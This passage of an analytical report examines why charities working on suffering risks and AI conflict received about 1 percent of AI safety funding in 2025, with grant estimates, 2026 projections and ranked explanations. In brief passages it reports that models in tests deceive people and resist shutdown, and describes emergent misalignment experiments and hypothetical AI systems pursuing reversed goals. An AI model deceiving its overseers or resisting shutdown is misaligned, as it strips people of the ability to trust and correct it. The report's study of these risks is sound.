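- $3 million for CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering, as if none of their money came from Macroscopic
- $0.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for Modeling Cooperation and the complex systems group
- about $1 million from the Foresight Institute, if it divided its grants equally between its four categories

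The result is about $35 million, or 6 to 7 percent of the total.

This estimate is almost certainly too high, because Macroscopic Ventures also lists animal welfare and AI governance and policy among its causes. According to Manifund, AI governance is the only AI programme named on Macroscopic's staff page, and one of its three grants associates works on animal welfare. Subtracting $3 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation and at most $2.8 million for CLR leaves at least $24 million of Macroscopic's giving unexplained. If half of that went to preventing AI conflict and malevolence (an invented proportion), the minority's share would be about 3.5 percent.

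Some relevant money came from funders outside the minority who prioritize these risks. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers set up with philanthropic partners, supported a University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of language models, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Longview has a private fund for work on digital minds but publishes no total for it. Including such grants would raise total spending on relevant subjects, but that total would be weak evidence of how many donors were worried about s-risks.

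Manifund's larger database, Trace (2026), records thousands of AI safety grants. It would not settle how much goes to s-risk and conflict work either, because AI assigned most of its cause labels and some of the fund totals are guesses.

### Growth in 2026

Manifund also estimates what funders will give in 2026. The table groups the smaller ones together.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
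| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not available | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Sum | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The 2026 sum probably contains more double counting. For instance, Tallinn funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving and also funds Lightcone Commons, a new grant program in the "Others" row. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a lower estimate of about $1.6 billion for the year.

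Macroscopic expects to more than triple its giving, but the whole field is growing at about the same rate, so its share would stay at a little over 5 percent. Its share of grants could fall, because the $100 million is a ceiling and may include investments, although Macroscopic's grants page, which Manifund quotes, describes it as money to give away.

Coefficient committed $352 million in grants in August 2026. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment organization called Resolution, was about 27 times what the specialist s-risk and conflict charities received in 2025.

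The joint fund for multi-agent safety will add $10 million to spending on conflict and cooperation if its partners award the full amount. With another $3 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation, the total would be $13 million, more than four times the 2025 estimate. This would raise the field's share of all AI safety funding only from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. Part of the joint fund's money may also come from the foundation, in which case the total counts some money twice.

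### Expected giving by AI company staff

A much larger change could come from shareholders in AI companies. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that the company matches its employees' donations on unusually generous terms. She values the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion.

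Her combined estimate for the foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees is about $370 billion, according to The Next Web. It excludes OpenAI's employees, whose plans are less clear. The foundation is a separate institution with its own priorities, so its wealth is not evidence of what the employees will do with theirs.

Estimates of what Anthropic's employees will give vary widely. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, uses a cautious figure of $10.9 billion and an alternative of $60 billion. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* guesses that employees own 24 percent of the company and have pledged 65 percent of that. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, those pledges would be worth about $150 billion.

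Only part of this will go to AI safety. In the LessWrong essay, the author guesses that employees will donate 14 percent of their holdings well, or about $32 billion at the same valuation. The author presents the percentages as quick guesses, and one commenter expects most of the money to go to uncontroversial safety research that AI companies already do themselves. In the donation model, AI safety in a strict sense receives an estimated $6.84 billion a year, but the main result includes only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. Much of their wealth is projected to become available in 2028.

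No public pledge by staff at either company appears to set money aside for s-risks. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum post, cites a report by the news site Transformer that lists AI safety, animal welfare and global health as the expected causes. This is weak evidence because the post relies on an AI-written summary of the report. The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, with no mention of s-risks.

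The LessWrong essay measures a donation's value by how much it reduces the chance of an AI takeover. A grant that made a takeover less cruel but no less likely would have no value by that measure. Some employees may still care about s-risks and give privately, or fund AI welfare research for related reasons.

Even a small number of such donors could greatly increase the field's funding. One percent of the model's $6.84 billion would be $68 million a year, about 23 times what the charities that focus explicitly on s-risks received in 2025.

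## Why the share stayed small

Charities that specialize in s-risks and AI conflict received about 1 percent of AI safety funding in 2025. The main reason was probably doubt that s-risks are likely or preventable. Many donors' hopes for a good future mattered almost as much, and the field also had too few people and projects. Caution about publicity, reliance on one main funder and overlap with alignment work mattered less.

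To explain the small share, a problem must affect s-risk work more than the rest of AI safety. For example, funders struggle to find good projects throughout AI safety, but this would shrink the s-risk share only if good s-risk projects were even harder to find.

### Hopes for a good future

People who expect a wonderful future have strong reason to prevent extinction, and some of them held influential positions. Nick Beckstead, who helped investigate Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant, had argued in his dissertation that the future could be astronomically valuable. Knutsson notes that Beckstead and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord were trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Knutsson accuses the centre of compiling a syllabus for university lecturers that one-sidedly promoted its trustees' writing.

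Donors who agree on the facts can still have opposite priorities if they give the same outcomes different moral weights. Suppose two donors agree that, if humanity survives, there is a 90 percent chance of a good future and a 10 percent chance of a terrible one (invented numbers). Both value extinction at 0 and the good future at +1. The first donor values the terrible future at −1, so survival is worth 0.9 minus 0.1, or 0.8, on average. The second values it at −10, so survival is worth 0.9 minus 1, or −0.1, and only the first donor has a reason to fund extinction prevention.

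Effective altruists have argued about which donor is closer to the truth. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz concluded that reducing extinction risk does good in expectation. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* replies that the answer depends on how humanity would die out. If wild animals' lives contain more bad than good, and would continue to, a disaster that ended all life on Earth might be an improvement. Even if Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right, extinction may not be the best problem to work on, since other ways of improving the future may do more good.

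MacAskill gives a reason to rank no risk above extinction, and it doesn't require guessing how good the future will be. People who survive can keep learning about morality and act on what they learn, but extinction would permanently end that chance. DiGiovanni replies that many s-risks would end it too. AI systems that had permanently disempowered people would not act on later human moral progress, and civilizations scattered across space might be too far apart to coordinate.

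Surveys give only indirect evidence about these hopes. Jamie E and Moss (2024) found in *EA Survey* that 46 percent of effective altruists surveyed in 2022 thought effects on the very long-term future were the most important consideration in doing good, while 37 percent disagreed. Respondents to a later supplement would, on average, have given 23 percent of resources to AI risks and 16 percent to other existential risks, but s-risks were not a separate option. In *EA Survey 2024*, 35 percent of respondents considered AI risk a top priority, but some of them may have feared vast suffering more than extinction. Most respondents were not large donors.

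Grant records support the view that values explain the small share, since most money for suffering risks (s-risks) comes from people with suffering-focused views. Macroscopic's leaders came from the organizations that first developed the idea of s-risks. Among funders with other priorities, Open Philanthropy gave $1 million in 2019, and Jaan Tallinn's 2025 round included $200,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's predecessor advised donors who rejected its premises to give elsewhere.

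Values alone can't explain why the share stayed small. Even the first donor in the example would value turning a terrible future into a good one more than preventing extinction, so that donor should still fund s-risk work unless terrible futures are unlikely or hard to prevent.

### Doubts about likelihood and tractability

80,000 Hours says it focuses more on extinction than on suffering risks partly because it thinks suffering risks are unlikely. It also knows of fewer promising opportunities to work on them than on its top priorities. Although it is not a funder, it advises many of the people AI safety funders support.

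One reason to doubt suffering risks is that very few people want to cause suffering on a vast scale. Most agents try to avoid suffering, and a civilization able to settle other planets would have strong incentives to prevent such a catastrophe. There is also no direct evidence of these risks, because nothing comparable has happened.

The best reply is that suffering can happen without anyone wanting it. DiGiovanni points to factory farming, which killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Farmers wanted cheap meat, and new technology let them produce much more of it. Digital slavery could arise the same way. Factory farming is good evidence that people will tolerate enormous suffering as a side effect of something they want, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate threats between AI systems, which are CLR's main concern.

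Even people who worry about s-risks disagree about how likely they are. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued that s-risks were comparable to extinction in severity and probability. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst ones seem much less likely. A rough guess in *Why aren't more of us working to prevent AI hell*, a LessWrong discussion, implies a chance of about 1 to 9 percent.

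That range matters to a donor because a grant that removes a given fraction of the total risk does nine times as much good at the top as at the bottom.

Another doubt is whether anyone can predict how today's actions will affect the distant future, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. A new law or moral norm might reduce cruelty for fifty years and then provoke a backlash that makes it worse. DiGiovanni replies that some states of the world, once reached, would last almost indefinitely. For instance, the first AI system to defeat its rivals might protect its own goals from change. Someone who influenced those goals beforehand would not have to predict the politics of every later century.

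This reply reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. DiGiovanni acknowledges that it may be very hard to tell which lasting states are more likely to lead to s-risks. Extinction is a clearer target for donors, because everyone knows what it would look like and that it would be permanent. A donor can therefore be fairly sure that preventing it changes the distant future, even while doubting that the change will be good.

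Debates among effective altruists suggest that many of them worry about tractability. During *Existential Choices Debate Week*, an EA Forum event in March 2025, participants considered whether extra effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to improving futures in which humanity survives. They repeatedly asked what anyone could do to improve those futures, and at least one favored reducing extinction risk mainly because the alternative seemed so intractable.

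Donors to s-risk research have to accept a higher chance of having no impact at all, and this community is divided over doing so. Jamie E and Moss found that 66 percent were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of a high impact. But only 37 percent endorsed being roughly neutral about risk if that made it more likely that they would have no impact, and 41 percent disagreed.

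Several grant decisions are consistent with these doubts. Open Philanthropy called the Effective Altruism Foundation's work speculative, and the main group of evaluators in Tallinn's 2025 round recommended nothing for CLR. But research on AI takeover was also speculative when donors began to fund it, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) still expresses willingness to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics. Researchers can now watch models deceive people and resist shutdown in tests, which makes a takeover easier to take seriously, but they have no comparable evidence of AI systems threatening one another with mass suffering.

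### Overlap with alignment, and the near-miss argument

A donor might skip s-risk charities because they believe ordinary alignment work already prevents most s-risks. This is partly right, since keeping AI systems under control would remove some routes to s-risks and give people more time to decide how to settle space without spreading suffering. If the best ways to reduce s-risks also serve other purposes, the problem is less neglected than it appears from the small number of specialists.

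80,000 Hours, which puts extinction first, recommends many ways to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes but considers only some of them directly relevant to suffering risks. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that an AI system could faithfully adopt society's present values and still cause immense suffering, because those values give too little priority to preventing it. Such a system might also make these flaws permanent.

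People who care about animals have a version of the same dispute. *AGI & Animals*, an EA Forum discussion from March 2026, was about whether advanced AI that goes well for humans would also go well for animals. One participant thought an aligned superintelligence could give people wise moral advice and help wild animals, whom people hardly know how to help now. Another saw in the final vote a small majority for the opposite view and a lot of uncertainty.

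On his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik sets out the near-miss argument that some alignment work could make s-risks more likely. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to create minds, but one that almost shares human values may create a great many, and a small mistake could make their lives terrible.

In the first of Tomasik's two examples, engineers give an AI system a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximize them, but an error reverses the sign, so the system seeks the worst possible world. A more accurate description makes the result worse. If people had persuaded the engineers to include insects, the system would torment insects as well.

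In the second case, people ask an AI system to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it produces huge numbers of beings with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This would be much less bad than the first case because the system isn't trying to cause suffering, but Tomasik considers it somewhat more realistic.

People sometimes write the opposite of what they mean. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign was asked about a suspicious email and replied that it was "legitimate". He had meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into the account. Either a correct answer or gibberish would have prevented the breach, but the aide's answer was nearly correct.

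The argument troubles people who want to reduce suffering because even a small chance of error can outweigh the possible benefit. Suppose the future would by default contain one millionth of the suffering that technology could produce. An AI system designed to reduce suffering can remove at most that millionth. If an error reverses its goal, it produces the full amount. With a one-in-100,000 chance of such an error, the expected harm is ten times the greatest possible benefit. Giving the system this goal would therefore be a mistake unless the chance of reversal were below about one in a million.

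The figure of one millionth is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the default future contained a hundredth of the possible suffering, the chance of reversal would have to exceed about 1 percent before the concern did more harm than good. Engineers could also reduce the chance of reversal by having separate teams specify the goal and by checking the system's behaviour before giving it any power.

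Modern language models may be open to a failure similar to a flipped sign in a formula for human values, though they contain no such formula. In experiments on emergent misalignment, a little bad training made helpful models talk like villains. A model has to know a good deal about what people value to play a convincing villain, so better knowledge of human values could make a malicious model more dangerous. This connection is speculative, but it may be a better guide to near misses than errors in a formula.

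Donors can accept this argument and still fund alignment. Tomasik describes the risk of a near miss as a curve that peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment. With no alignment research the risk would be almost zero, because nobody would have aimed AI systems at human values, and with perfect alignment it would be zero. Nobody knows which side of the peak the world is on, so he recommends research on avoiding near misses, such as ways to keep an AI system's design far from any that could cause fates worse than death.

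He also doubts that near misses are worse overall than complete failures. A system that nearly shares human values might refuse to simulate people being tortured, whereas a paperclip maximizer would run such a simulation if it were useful. A near miss might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer minds that can suffer.

Overlap explains the funding record poorly. Large funders who were relying on it would probably have said so when asked about s-risks, since it is an inoffensive reason, but Open Philanthropy gave quite different reasons for its ambivalence in 2019. Under this explanation, donors who focus on s-risks would also be expected to give heavily to alignment, but Macroscopic does not list alignment among its focus areas.

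### Too few people and projects

The shortage of people keeps the amount donors could spend fairly low. Paying all of the 50 or so specialists $200,000 a year each (an invented figure) would cost $10 million a year, less than 2 percent of the money that went to AI safety in 2025. Even a donor fully convinced by the case for s-risks could not have quickly raised the share to 10 percent without first bringing many more people into the field.

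There is good evidence of a shortage of people and projects to fund. The CLR Fund often had money left over, and CLR had to cut its training of newcomers because staff left. Even the Cooperative AI Foundation, which draws on a much larger group of academics, funded very few of its applicants in 2024.

In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving says that it and other funders also receive no promising applications for most of the AI safety work they would like to see. That work includes better model specifications (documents that describe how an AI model should behave) and software to protect AI systems from theft. Yet Coefficient found enough projects to fund on a large scale. It had spent years paying for fellowships and courses that produced new researchers, while nobody had spent on that scale to recruit people to work on suffering risks.

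Funders who want a field to grow can treat a shortage of people as a reason to spend, as they did with research on digital minds. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, May 2025) announced a programme run by Longview Philanthropy with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic. Only a few dozen people worked full-time on the subject, about as many as worked on s-risks, and the field had no established way of training more. The programme offered fellowships for researchers with doctorates, living stipends for people changing careers, and money for new organizations. Longview ran another call in 2026 with grants of all three kinds (Longview Philanthropy, *Request for Proposals*).

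The shortage of s-risk researchers is partly a result of funders' lack of interest, but it still explains why donors who were already interested could not spend more. Lack of money was also a limit, since CLR ran short at the end of 2022 and the Center for Reducing Suffering has relied on low pay.

### Caution about publicity

People who work on s-risks often choose not to publish. Cook (2025) says in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that much of CLR's research on when to intervene against s-risks remains private. This research is partly meant to determine whether an apparently helpful measure could make matters worse. Describing an effective threat in detail, for example, might help someone make one. But donors who can't read the research have to take its quality on trust.

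The 2019 guidelines added another limit by asking writers to play down pessimism about the future. Knutsson understood them to bind the Effective Altruism Foundation's staff and grantees. He also thinks people who publicly criticize such arrangements risk hurting their chances of getting a job or a grant, so outsiders may hear less disagreement than there is.

Dustin Moskovitz has been unusually open about how reputation can affect a funder. In 2024 his foundation, Good Ventures, declined to support research on the moral status of digital minds, although Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it. Moskovitz said digital minds deserved moral concern, but he worried that the grants would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. He also found defending unusual grants took energy he wanted to use elsewhere. He hoped another funder would take on the subject. Good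 Ventures became open to funding it again in October 2025.

The episode concerned digital minds rather than s-risks, but it shows that a donor can take a problem seriously and still refuse to fund it because of how that might look. Open Philanthropy had a similar concern about communication in 2019.

CLR's annual reviews show no second grant from Open Philanthropy after the guidelines, though the guidelines should have brought in more money if poor communication had been the main obstacle. CLR's private research doesn't explain the lack of a second grant well either, because some of Open Philanthropy's staff already knew CLR's work.

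The Center for Reducing Suffering openly defends suffering-focused ethics, yet its budget is far smaller than that of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The two groups differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that publicity fails to attract donors. Secrecy may have deterred some recruits and small donors, but probably not the largest funders.

### One main funder and several names

Relying on Macroscopic made the field fragile, as CLR's staff found after the collapse of FTX. AI safety as a whole also relied on one funder, which Open Philanthropy called a structural risk in 2024. Unlike this field, though, AI safety has since found more donors. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before, although this total covers all its causes.

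The field depends on Macroscopic mostly because other donors lack interest, so this dependence doesn't explain why they stayed away. Macroscopic's own budget also doesn't seem to have been the limit recently, since its giving appears to have grown while the CLR Fund almost stopped making grants.

Some s-risk money may be hard to see because funders describe the work in other terms. A grant to study spite can count as cooperative AI, one to keep dictators from gaining control of AI as governance, and one to prevent digital slavery as AI welfare. zdgroff argues for studying digital minds because today's AI systems could be ancestors of those that shape the future, and early policies toward them could last a long time. This closely resembles the case for reducing s-risks, but zdgroff presents it as an argument about the moral status of AI systems and prefers projects that look good from many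 points of view.

Such descriptions don't necessarily hide anything, and they can't account for most of the gap. Counting every dollar that Macroscopic gave in 2025 would raise the share to only 6 or 7 percent.

### Which explanations have the most support

The table ranks the six explanations and separates the reasons that organizations gave from what one has to infer.

| Rank | Explanation | What organizations or funders said | What is inferred |
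|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubt about likelihood and tractability | 80,000 Hours gives low likelihood as part of its reason for focusing on extinction; Open Philanthropy called the work speculative | Other large donors had the same doubts |
| 2 | Hopes for a good future | Open Philanthropy had reservations about suffering-focused work but shared its basic aim | Donors' moral weights decided where they gave |
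| 3 | Too few people and projects | CLR's predecessor could not spend all its grant money | More applicants would have attracted much more money |
| 4 | Caution about publicity | Open Philanthropy asked for careful communication; Moskovitz described the costs of defending unusual grants | More openness would have brought in large donors |
| 5 | One main funder and relabelling | CLR said it might struggle without its main funder | Some grants with broader names had an s-risk motive |
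| 6 | Overlap with alignment | None of the funders discussed here gave this reason | Some funders assume that alignment is enough |

Some of the evidence fits more than one explanation. Macroscopic may avoid the term "s-risk" because it is cautious about publicity or because its priorities have changed. The CLR Fund may have unspent money because too few people applied or because the problem offers few good projects. A successful recruitment drive would help to show which explanation is right for the CLR Fund. If dozens of capable new researchers still couldn't find projects worth funding, the obstacle would be the problem itself.

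Doubt and values are the hardest explanations to separate. A donor who thinks s-risks are very unlikely and a donor who mainly wants a flourishing future will both give most of their money to prevent extinction, and perhaps make one small grant to CLR. Open Philanthropy mentioned both concerns when it referred to the "speculative and suffering-focused nature" of the work.

If values were the only obstacle, donors who already give suffering special weight should have spent nearly all their money on s-risks. But the CLR Fund left money unused, and CLR probably received less than a tenth of Macroscopic's 2025 grants. This evidence is not decisive, because Macroscopic may regard some of its other grants as s-risk work. Still, it suggests that promising ways to reduce s-risks are hard to find, even for people who badly want to find them, which is why doubt ranks slightly above values as a reason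 the share stayed small.
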